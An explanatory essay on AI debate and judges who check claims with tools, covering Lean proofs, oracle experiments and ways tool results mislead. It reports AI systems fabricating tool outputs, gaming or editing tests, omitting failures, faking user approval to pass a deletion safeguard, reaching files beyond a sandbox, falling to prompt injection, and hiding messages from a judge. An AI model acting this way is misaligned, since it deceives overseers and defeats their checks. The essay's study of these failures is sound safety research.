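Kernels can have bugs as well. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes one, fixed in July, that allowed a proof of any statement, even when the judge used comparator. An independent kernel, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but the researcher who found it showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda. A language model helped find another kernel bug, fixed six days before the first, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Using more kernels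 makes such bugs harder to exploit, since a false proof has to pass all of them.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel can show only that the formal statement is true. People have to decide whether it is "the intended statement", in the words of the Lean Language Reference.

Suppose the question is whether a program correctly sorts any list of numbers. Alice says yes and submits a proof of this statement:

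*For every list, the program's output is in ascending order.*

The proof is correct and Lean accepts it. Bob asks the judge to run the program on the list 3, 1, 3. The program returns 1, 3, which is in ascending order but is missing one of the 3s. A program that always returned an empty list would also satisfy Alice's statement.

Alice adds the condition that every number in the input appears in the output and vice versa. She proves this too, but the program still loses a 3, because the condition only requires 1 and 3 to appear in both lists. The statement has to say that each number appears *the same number of times* in both lists, which Alice can't prove because it is false for her program. Lean correctly accepted both of her proofs. The mistake was in how she translated "sorts any list" into a formal statement, and Bob exposed it by running the program once.

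Real translations fail in similar ways. In January 2026, months before OpenAI's unrelated result, Lean users discussed a repository that was supposed to formalise the Navier–Stokes problem. In the thread, which includes posts by Skrivan and Chow (2026), one user noticed that the definition of a solution allowed the region of space to be empty. An equation that must hold at every point holds automatically when there are no points, so a "solution" could meet the definition without describing any fluid.

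Fermat's Last Theorem was a much easier case because its statement fits on one line. Humans wrote that line, and comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a reference file. The judge doesn't need to read the thousands of intermediate statements. If one of them is weaker than its name suggests, the proof is still valid if the weaker version is enough for the next step.

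The release names some intermediate theorems after Ribet, Mazur and others, but they cover only the special cases that the proof needs. The names can mislead anyone who uses these results elsewhere, and the documentation warns readers not to cite them as the general theorems. A debater who said that Lean had verified Ribet's theorem could point to a real file with that name. The judge would have to read the theorem statement in the file to see that the claim went too far.

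The agents also made mistakes when writing statements. They usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and Anthropic reports that this caught several false ones. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. The same evening, an agent found that it had approved another false statement after cancelling a term on the wrong side of an equation.

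Mistakes like these waste time, but they can't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem, because a false statement has no valid proof. A true statement that means something other than what was intended is more dangerous, since Lean will accept its proof without warning. The Fermat and Navier–Stokes cases show that both kinds of mistake happen in serious mathematics. They don't show how often, and an error rate measured on school problems or one-line theorems might be a poor guide to statements that need pages of definitions.

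### What debaters could argue about

Because Lean checks the proof, debaters can concentrate on the formal statement, which is usually short enough for the judge to follow. They should settle the statement before either side submits a proof. Otherwise a debater could see what it can prove and then choose a translation of the claim into Lean to match.

The most useful objection is a concrete case in which the formal statement does not match the original question, such as the list 3, 1, 3 or the empty region. The judge can often confirm such a case with a tool. In the January thread, Skrivan considered writing a Lean proof that the repository's central claim led to a contradiction. Such a proof would have settled the matter without further argument.

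Debaters can also point out conventions that a judge might not know. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A formula that looks right on paper may therefore mean something different in Lean.

If the debaters can't agree on a translation, each could submit its own. If one of them can prove in Lean that the two are equivalent, the judge can use either. If they aren't equivalent, the debaters can look for an example that satisfies only one of them and ask the judge whether it fits the intended meaning of the question. In the sorting dispute, the judge would only have to decide whether a sorted list should keep both 3s. Equivalent translations can still share a mistake, so the judge should also test the agreed translation on a few cases where the right answer is obvious.

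## Does a judge who can check some claims judge better?

Most judges will be able to check only a few claims in a debate. They have to choose which to check and decide how much each result should change their minds, and they can do both badly. In an April 2026 experiment, AI judges who could check one or two claims gave more wrong verdicts than judges who could check none.

### A judge with a few questions to ask

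The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 invent three continents and describe each in about a page, so that no other model could know the facts from its training. Claude also wrote 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The blockade had strengthened the Compact, which learned to smelt iron, while the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue.

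Two copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge was either a third copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and it saw only the transcript.

Before giving its verdict, the judge could ask an oracle a limited number of questions. The oracle was another copy of the larger model that could see the description. The judge could only ask whether the text supported a particular assertion, and the oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

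The dishonest debater won this often:

| Questions allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates only) | Not run |

One question raised the larger judge's wrong verdicts from 6 to 28. The smaller judge's wrong verdicts rose from 59 to 68 with one question, which could be chance, and to 83 with two, which is harder to attribute to chance. The smaller judge couldn't be tested with 20 questions because the text didn't fit in its context window.

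The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had got right without the oracle and wrong with it. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the oracle had rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater that the judge had asked about. For example, a judge asked whether the text stated that a state called the Directorate had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text stated that the Directorate had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute, so the right answer was "not addressed". The oracle answered "no", which made the true claim that the Directorate had paid look false.

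In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the oracle correctly confirmed something the dishonest debater had said, but the fact had little to do with the question. The judge took the confirmation as a sign that the dishonest debater had the better argument.

A more reliable oracle would prevent many of the wrong rejections. An interpreter doesn't misread a program the way a language model can misread a page. But even a perfect oracle would confirm irrelevant facts if the judge asked about them.

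The judge also chose its questions after the debate had ended, so the honest debater could not suggest a better question or explain that the oracle had misunderstood. In debate theory, by contrast, the opponent leads the judge to the disputed point, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge then needs to inspect very little of the transcript.

These numbers have other limitations. The larger judge was right in 98% of debates without checking anything, so the oracle could lower its accuracy a lot but raise it by at most two percentage points. The experiment didn't measure how often the judge could pick the right answer without reading the debate, so some of the wrong answers may have sounded wrong on their own. All the debaters and judges were fairly old models from one family, and nobody had trained the debaters to win.

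The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that many checks solve the problem. If the judge's true error rate were still 5.3%, as it was with five questions, it would have about a 12% chance of judging all 39 debates correctly.

### How much should one "no" change?

A judge can use an unreliable oracle sensibly if it knows roughly how unreliable the oracle is. Suppose that, after reading a debate, the judge is 98% sure that side A is honest. The oracle answers "no" to 10% of an honest side's claims, because it sometimes misreads the text, and to 60% of a dishonest side's claims. The judge asks about one of A's claims, and the oracle answers "no".

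Imagine 1,000 debates like this one. A is honest in 980 of them, and the oracle rejects its claim in 98. A is dishonest in the other 20, and the oracle rejects its claim in 12. The judge therefore sees 110 rejections, and A is honest in 98 of those cases:

98 / (98 + 12) ≈ 0.89

The judge should still be about 89% sure that A is honest. A "no" is six times as likely if A is dishonest, but the judge began with odds of 49 to 1 that A is honest, and dividing by six leaves about 8 to 1. If the judge rules against A because of the single "no", it will be wrong in about 89% of these cases.

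A second "no", about an unrelated claim, would lower the judge's confidence to about 58%, and a third would lower it to about 18%, so only the third should change the verdict.

The next table compares two judges who use this oracle to check A's claims. One rules against A if the oracle answers "no" even once. The other combines all the answers as above and rules for the side more likely to be honest. The figures depend on the assumption that the oracle's mistakes are independent.

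| Claims checked | Wrong verdicts if any "no" is decisive | Wrong verdicts if the judge weighs every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 10.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 40.2% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 86.1% | 0.1% |

The careful judge gains nothing from one or two checks because no result would change its verdict. Five checks help a little, and 20 help a great deal. The careless judge gets worse with every check because each of an honest debater's claims has a 10% risk of being rejected, so at least one almost certainly will be.

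The larger judge in the experiment fell between these extremes. Asking one question made its judgments worse by about as much as it would for the careless judge, but the larger judge recovered as it asked more questions.

Checks are much more useful when the judge is unsure. If the judge is only 60% sure that A is honest, a single question to the same oracle cuts its error rate from 40% to 22%. A judge with a limited number of checks should therefore use them on close debates.

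By the same arithmetic, irrelevant facts should have no effect. Suppose the oracle confirms that the Confederacy kept control of its mountain passes during the blockade. If that would be equally likely whether the blockade had strengthened or weakened the Compact, the odds stay the same. The smaller judge mistakenly counted the "yes" without accounting for how likely it would have been if the other side were right.

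Models often have trouble with this kind of reasoning. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios that required them to decide how far to rely on an imperfect partner. The models frequently paid for checks that could not improve their decisions. When told how reliable their partners were, they avoided some mistakes but made new ones, so giving a judge the oracle's error rate may not be enough.

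### Judges who check the critic and judges who summarise it

Elasky and colleagues studied what judges without an oracle do with a critic's objections. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as the debater and a weaker one as the judge. Three pairs worked on programming-contest problems and two on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one.

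One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer. In debate, a second copy, the critic, chose whether to agree with it. Both then made further speeches, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. Because no model had to defend an answer it had judged wrong, this version of consultancy was a fairer comparison for debate than the consultancies in which half the consultants had to argue for a wrong answer.

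Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 61% of the answers are correct, a judge that approves every answer is right 61% of the time but scores only 38 out of 100.

Debate improved the score for three of the five pairs. To find out why, an AI reviewer read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded whether each judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the program on an input or solving the puzzle independently:

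| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
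| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The judges that gained from debate kept checking when a critic was present. The other two checked less and often just summarised what the critic had said, treating claims they could have tested as testimony. When they saw only the critic's opening assessment, they checked even less, at rates of 16% for gpt-oss-20B and 25% for Qwen3-4B.

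The reviewer was a single model, and no one had measured how often people would agree with it. Each percentage rests on 51 to 89 verdicts, so it could be off by 10 points or more. Even with errors of that size, the gap between 82% and 31% would be large.

It's less clear that checking caused the gains. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so even a judge that checked carefully could have learned little from it. The judges that checked were also mostly more capable models. Five pairs are too few to separate these explanations.

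Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. In the three pairs that improved, wrong approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while rejections of correct answers hardly changed. This matters if the verdicts are used as rewards in training, because every wrong approval rewards the model for a bad answer.

### What "checking" meant in these debates

None of these judges could run a program, so they traced the code by reading it and wrote down what they thought it would do. Elasky and colleagues' transcripts show how much such tracing can achieve and how it fails.

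In one contest problem, a program must build a tree, which is a set of nodes that branch out from a single root. The tree must have a given number of nodes, and their sizes must add up to a given total. A node's size counts the node itself and every node below it. If no such tree exists, the program should print "No". With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below 3.

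Without a debate, the judge traced the three examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, and approved the program. After the debate, it made up a new test with three nodes and a total of 3. It worked out that the program would print "Yes" and a tree whose total is 5, and correctly rejected it.

Elasky and colleagues present this as a success for the critic, but the critic had officially endorsed the program. Partway through its reasoning, the critic found that the program accepted impossible totals. It then cited an instruction not to change its position and went back to defending the code. The judge based its test on the weakness the critic had found and marked both the program and the critic's assessment wrong.

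Something similar happened with one of the puzzles, where the critic noticed that the proposed grid contained two copies of the input but then dropped the objection and agreed with the answer. The judge returned to the objection, concluded that each example contained only one copy, and rejected the grid. In the consultancy on the same puzzle, the judge had accepted the proposer's rule and checked only that the grid followed it.

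The dispute over whether a program fails on the input 0 also looks different in the full transcript. The program printed there contains the special rule that, according to Elasky and colleagues' summary, the judge invented. It correctly prints 1, so the judge was right about that input. The program is still wrong, because it prints 16 instead of 20 for the input 4. Accurate tools are of limited use when the critic picks the wrong input. If the judge had been able to run the critic's test, the program would have passed, and the judge would have had even more reason to approve it.

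Judges also reported faults that did not exist. In a problem about dividing students into two teams, both debaters correctly said that the program worked. The judge overruled them, claiming that the program would overwrite the last item of a list in certain cases, although the preceding line of code prevents this. It then wrote two different traces of the same example, neither of which matched the program's actual output.

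The judge's prompt may have encouraged this, because it required an independent check and warned against trusting the proposer. When Elasky and colleagues removed those instructions, the same Qwen judge did better in consultancies and about as well in debates, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. They consider the smaller figure more reliable for that pair. gpt-oss-20B did worse with the simpler prompt, partly because it often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

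### Do judges check the critic or just follow it?

A judge can write out a long check and still end up agreeing with the critic. In the three pairs that gained from debate, the judge's score was within about three points of the critic's, as one would expect if the judge mostly adopted the critic's view.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, compared debates in which the critic was right with those in which it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of answers it classified correctly, fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when it was wrong. The authors concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic. Some of the drop arises because critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, which the judge would also find hard. The judge and critic also came from the same family of models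 and may share blind spots.

This makes the high checking rates less reassuring. They cover only correct verdicts, and a judge that traces code by reading it can be led to the result it expects. A judge that runs the code in an interpreter would see the same output whatever the critic predicted.

The update also added mathematics problems, which brought the number of comparisons to eight, and debate beat consultancy in five. In one of those five, gpt-oss on mathematics, debate won mainly because hearing only one side lowered the judge's score. The judge scored 74.6 after a debate and 68.2 after a consultancy, but 75.0 when it saw only the answer.

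Debate also helped less when the judge was a stronger model. When the 122B Qwen model judged the programming debates instead of the 35B one, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge could find more of the errors itself, so it needed a critic less.

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with human debaters, raised two objections in the comments on the update. One was that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it penalises judges that approve most answers, as they tend to do in consultancies. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which showed debate still ahead by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three pairs from the original paper that had improved. The choice of score therefore doesn't explain the result.

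His other objection, that a critic that is free to agree isn't an adversary, is harder to answer. He thought the arrangement sounded like "a scaffolded grader" rather than a debate, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates weren't adversarial. Their results therefore show that an independent second opinion can help a weak judge, but they don't show what happens when the critic is rewarded for misleading the judge.

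### Rebuttals and the earlier negative results

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first assessment. In the pairs that improved, judges reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions whether or not they saw the later speeches. With the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts on programs from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, without improving the judge's score. Adding a second independent consultant didn't help, so the critic's benefit didn't come just from giving the judge more text.

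For judges that can't run anything, one critique may therefore be enough, and it takes much less compute than a full debate. Rebuttals may be more useful when a tool is involved. The ones in these experiments added arguments but no new results, whereas a rebuttal could also explain why the oracle had misread a claim, or name a better input to try. Rebuttals could also matter more in training, which these experiments didn't include.

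A few months earlier, in February 2026, the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, had been much more pessimistic. They reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. Their judges were the small models GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B. Showing the judge only the proposed answers, without arguments, usually worked at least as well as either method.

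The worst results came from programming debates in which each debater had written its own solution and both were wrong. GPT-5-nano gave the right verdict in 11% of these debates, compared with 62% after consultancies. It seems to have treated disagreement between two confident debaters as proof that one of them was right. Bowman's rule that a judge should stay at 50-50 until one side has made a full case would not have fixed this, because the judge needed to be able to reject both solutions.

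Elasky and colleagues later attributed much of the problem to flaws they found in BigCodeBench, the source of the programming tasks. But debate also failed to help in most of the puzzle conditions, which didn't use that benchmark. The exception was a version in which the debaters wrote four candidates for each speech and used the one that scored best. On puzzles with one proposer and a critic, this raised GPT-5-nano's accuracy after debates from 72.6% to 80.1%, compared with 75.0% after consultancies with the same selection. Better arguments may therefore help, as well as better judges.

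### Choosing checks and weighing the results

A check is most useful when its result depends on which side is right, but judges often pick easier checks. In 35% to 70% of the cases where judges wrongly approved a program, depending on the pair, they had traced only test cases that the proposer or critic had supplied. On puzzles, they mostly assumed the proposer's rule was correct and confirmed that the answer followed it.

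Elasky and colleagues suggest asking the judge, before it decides, to name the check that would best distinguish the two sides' accounts. The judge could also state in advance what verdict it would give after each possible result. If every result would lead to the same verdict, the judge should choose a different check or save its check for a closer debate. Each question to an oracle should contain only one claim, so that the oracle doesn't reject a true statement because of an added detail such as "without dispute".

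Judges also need to know how far to trust the tool. When Llama's oracle answered "no", the judge gave the answer too much weight, and newer models do the same with other tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) secretly altered what tools returned to 14 models working alone. On questions the models could answer correctly without a tool, they switched to the altered answer 56% of the time with web search and 34% of the time with code execution. All 14 knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading altered search results, several answered that it was a monkey called Albert II.

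Telling the models to verify the tool's results made them less likely to accept a false one and barely reduced their accuracy when the tool was right. In a debate, developers could also measure how often the tool is wrong on claims with known answers. The judge could then use these measurements instead of the 10% and 60% in the example above, though it would still have to use them correctly.

A true result can also support less than the judge thinks. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether AI judges notice that a document is out of date. They caught fewer outdated documents when they also saw a line stating that no replacement was on record. The line was true, but a missing record doesn't show that a document is current. A dishonest debater could look for true results that mislead judges in this way, though judges can evidently make the mistake without a debater's influence.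 The effect is not universal, since the same paper cites work in which judges given a wrong reference answer often ignored it.

All of these judges were language models, and people may behave differently. Carro and colleagues tested both people and models as judges, without tools. Debate helped the people, but the results for models were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. People who were highly confident after a debate were also more often right, so a person's confidence might be a reasonable guide to which debates need a check.

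For human judges, the form of the result also matters. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to vet AI-generated answers using the full source document, passages retrieved from it, or an AI system's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full document and did about as well. They were also fast with the AI explanation, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long. If an oracle showed a human judge the sentence about the Directorate's payment instead of just answering "no", the judge could see that the text doesn't mention a dispute.

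## How can tool results mislead the judge?

In the earlier example of a hospital choosing a drug-dosing program, the main evidence was that a tool had found no overdose in the records of 10,000 patients. Such a result could mislead the judge in several ways. A debater might have made up the output without anyone running the check. The program might contain stored answers for exactly those patients, or someone might have planted the web page that lists the maximum safe doses. Or everything might be genuine, but a debater chose the result because it suggests something false.

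Researchers have hardly studied these faults in debates. The NYU pilots gave dishonest debaters a falsified execution trace, and one theoretical paper examines hidden messages. The rest of the evidence comes from AI systems that worked alone, wrote code for a reward, or answered questions from retrieved documents. It shows how models behave when a check decides whether they succeed, but not how often a debate opponent would catch them.

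### Results that no tool produced

Models sometimes report a tool result without having used the tool. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found real conversations in which a chatbot presented invented output as the result of running code. Some users objected to such claims, while others did not challenge them. More recently, according to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged in its system card for GPT-5.6 instances of the model "fabricating research results".

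Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, gave 13 models simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools and measured how often they reported results when no tool had run. Depending on the model, this happened in 0% to 42.5% of runs. It happened largely because, when a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same message, the software around the model accepted the answer and never carried out the request. Most of these models are now old, but the same design fault could affect a newer one.

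A real tool result can also mislead the judge if the request was wrong. Gurram secretly changed one detail in each model's first tool request, such as asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, but three AI judges, who compared the answers with a description of the task, detected a rise of only 2.5 points. The judge in a debate therefore needs to see the exact request as well as the result.

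Models fabricate more often when a tool fails silently than when it reports an error. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as an account balance, made it call a tool, and always returned something unusable. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either presented an invented value as real or gave a false reason for not answering. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but it happened 45.3% of the time when the tool reported "ok" with the value blacked out. Requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked cut the overall rate to 0.87%.

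Newer models still invent results. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that when a prompt asked for an unavailable tool, Claude Mythos 5 avoided making something up in 87% of cases, compared with 95% for Claude Opus 4.8. Those prompts were designed to tempt the models. In ordinary training, a model's final account clearly contradicts what it did much less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports such contradictions in 0.18% of that model's episodes, down from 0.59% for Opus 4.6 in the same training environments. The classifier used to detect them flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

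The judge can guard against invented outputs by rerunning the code in its own environment. Some checks can't be repeated, for instance because a web page has changed since. For these cases, *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the software hosting the model make every tool call itself and sign a receipt with a secret key that the model can't read. The receipt contains fingerprints of the request and the output. If a model cites a call that never happened, there is no valid receipt for it.

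A receipt proves that a tool call took place and what it returned. The debater may still misdescribe the output or infer too much from it, so *Actions with Receipts* (2026) reports whether a record is intact separately from whether it supports the claim.

A tool can also mislead the judge if it accepts evidence from the debater it is checking, because the debater can fabricate that evidence. Anthropic describes a similar failure from its internal use of the model Fable 5.1. A safeguard required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model satisfied it by quoting words the user had never written.

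Rerunning code is also risky because the judge's computer executes a program written by a debater that is trying to win. Anthropic reports that during an external test, Fable 5.1 could send code to a compiler outside its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it was supposed to work. In one of thousands of trials, it used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. It did not hide this or alter anything. Still, the judge needs to run each check where the code cannot reach the debate's records or any stored answers.

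### Tests that a wrong answer can pass

A program that just returns the expected answers to five tests will pass all five, even if it would fail a sixth. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model gets the reward without doing the task.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave AI models programming-contest problems in an environment where the models could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into their programs or editing the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly on some problems.

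A program can also pass its tests and fail in use without such obvious cheating. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Some of that gap may come from honest mistakes, but a judge who sees only the visible tests would be misled either way.

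Making the environment more secure doesn't stop models from trying to game their tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of frontier coding models from November, found that nearly every model tried to do so on many problems in a hardened environment. Some tried even after realising they were in a benchmark.

Most attempts to cheat during training fail. Anthropic had a model review training episodes for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. The reviewing model flagged such attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every recent Claude model compared in shared environments. In a large group of coding environments, however, cheating earned a reward in only about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models.

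When cheating often succeeds, it can make a test result useless. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR considered none of these figures reliable. A debater could still mislead a judge by citing the 270-hour figure, because it is a real result from a respected test.

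A debate can give the opponent the right to inspect the test and to choose new inputs. Gabor and colleagues' results support inspection, because an AI reviewer that read the code was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and additional hidden tests caught few that it had missed. Hidden tests were useful in SpecBench, where the faults appeared when features interacted. The opponent probably needs both rights, since a list of stored answers is easy to see in the code, but a bad interaction is easier to trigger than to notice.

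These rights help only if the opponent finds the weakness. Anthropic audited the environments in which Mythos 5.1 learned to operate a computer and found that about half rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. Its staff had looked for such openings beforehand, but partly with older models that were too weak to find them. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more of them when given much more computing time and better instructions. The same help might partly compensate for an opponent being weaker than the debater.

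An honest test may check less than the debater claimed. For example, a debater may claim that a program sorts lists correctly but prove only that its output is in ascending order, which could be true even if the program dropped some items. The opponent has to compare the test with the claim to find this gap, because inspecting the test for signs of cheating wouldn't reveal it.

### Planted documents and text addressed to the judge

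A debater that searches the web may retrieve pages that somebody wrote to deceive AI systems. Such a page can enter the debate as evidence even if the debater didn't write it and doesn't know it is false.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) measured how often planted passages lead a question-answering system to endorse a chosen false answer. It used 100 questions from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and NQ:

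| Planted passages | HotpotQA, no defence | NQ, no defence | HotpotQA, best defence | NQ, best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 42 | 11 | 7 |
| 5 | 77 | 59 | 9 | 2 |

An AI judge counted the endorsements and marked some other answers as uncertain. In a sample that people also reviewed, it agreed with them on 64 of the 69 answers that both considered clear. Of 27 endorsements that the researchers examined more closely, 22 depended on the planted text, and in 17 a single passage was enough.

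Adding a defence to the system's prompt didn't help. The system still endorsed the false answer on 55 to 76 questions, which was more than with no defence in three of the four tests. In one experiment, detectors set to a false-alarm rate of about 1% caught none of 18 successful deceptions. Telling the judge to be careful is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Some planted text contains instructions instead of false facts. For example, a web page might include a command for any AI system that reads it to do something its user never asked for. This is called indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, and every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus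 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were working as agents, and nobody in the competition was trying to change a judge's verdict.

Resistance has improved, but it weakens when an attacker can keep trying. On a benchmark built from such competitions, Anthropic reports a success rate of 0.1% against Fable 5.1 for a single attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. For most models from other developers, the figure within 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%. A debater in training would take part in many thousands of debates. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be:

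1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

Training would then reward the debater for whatever had worked, even if it first cited the page by accident.

To defend against this, the judge's tool can log where each document came from and when, and pass the document's text to the judge as data, so that any instructions in it carry no authority. Software can also screen the text first, as Anthropic does in many of its products before the model acts on a tool result.

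Treating a document as data can guard against instructions hidden in it, but not against false statements. The judge depends on the opponent to expose those using the log, for example by showing that the page appeared last week and that no other source supports it. But the opponent may retrieve the same planted pages and believe them too. Even if the opponent suspects that the pages were planted, it may be unable to prove it if nobody has published the truth.

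### True results that suggest something false

A debater can also mislead the judge with evidence that passes every check. In the oracle experiment, for example, the smaller judge gave weight to answers that were true but irrelevant.

*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) shows that a single true statement can be enough to mislead a model. The experimenters added one source-supported statement to medical and cybersecurity cases that a model had to assess. In one example, the statement was true but addressed a different kind of security flaw from the one that mattered. In an audit of the successful attempts on a model called Luna, 83.1% of the medical statements and 90.9% of the security ones passed a check against their sources and escaped a reviewer looking for the added text. These statements overturned about half of the decisions that Luna had originally got right. *Lying with Truths* (2026)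 describes how cooperating AI agents can use true fragments to create a false belief that judges later accept as fact.

Leaving out a tool result can also mislead the judge. In its June tests, Anthropic asked models to summarize records of programming work that included failures, such as tests that did not pass. It deliberately picked records that had already led a model to write a misleading summary. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half of the time, although Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did so much less often.

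*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* mathematically analyzes this freedom to choose evidence, in a debate where the verdict stays correct. In its example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe but picks evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict and may also form a belief about maintenance that nobody examined.

The model uses the version of doubly-efficient debate, described earlier, in which the oracle's answers vary. For each step, the debater states the probability that the result is 1 rather than 0. The protocol then draws the result at random using that probability, unless the opponent disputes it. The judge has to tolerate small errors in these probabilities.

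A debater can hide a message within that tolerance. Let Q be +1 if the message is "maintenance was neglected" and −1 if it is "maintenance was not neglected". The debater estimates each probability honestly, then shifts it slightly by an amount Δ:

stated probability = honest estimate + Δ × Q

Each shift is too small to dispute, but together they form a pattern that the judge can detect. Suppose the true chance of a one at every step is 50%, and the debater moves it up or down by one percentage point depending on the message. The protocol wouldn't allow a shift this large, but it makes the arithmetic easy. After 100 steps, the judge would see about 51 ones for one message and 49 for the other, and random variation of about 5 would hide the difference. After 10,000 steps, the totals would be about 5,100 and 4,900, with random variation of only about 50, so the judge could tell the messages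 apart.

The main result is that such a debater can keep winning while it sends the message. Let K be the sensitivity of the procedure to small errors, as before, and let d be 150 times K. If the shift is smaller than 1/(16d), the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the procedure itself returns 1. Meanwhile, the information that the transcript contains about Q grows at least in proportion to

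Δ² × T

where T is the number of steps, until the transcript has given away a substantial part of the message. For K = 1, the largest such shift is about 0.04 percentage points, and Δ² × T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. That is a lot, but the protocol is meant for very long procedures.

The theorem measures what the transcript reveals, not what the judge comes to believe. The message could be true, and a human judge might never notice it. There are no experiments, and the theorem assumes that the outcome of every step is uncertain. It does show that a debate can lead to a correct verdict and still reveal other information to the judge. Debaters have much more room to convey such information in an ordinary debate, where they choose their own evidence and wording.

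The proposed defence lets the opponent challenge a run of statements as well as a single one. This helps because random errors mostly cancel over many steps, while a steady shift in one direction adds up. If the opponent may challenge the last W steps together, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, and a debater whose shift is at least 1/(d√W) wins at most once in 150 debates. To catch the shift of 0.04 points, W has to be about 256.

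In such a challenge, the judge must sample answers for every step in the run. With K = 1, the printed formula gives about 11 billion answers, compared with about 20 million for a dispute over one step. The guarantee also covers only a steady shift, not every way to hide a message.

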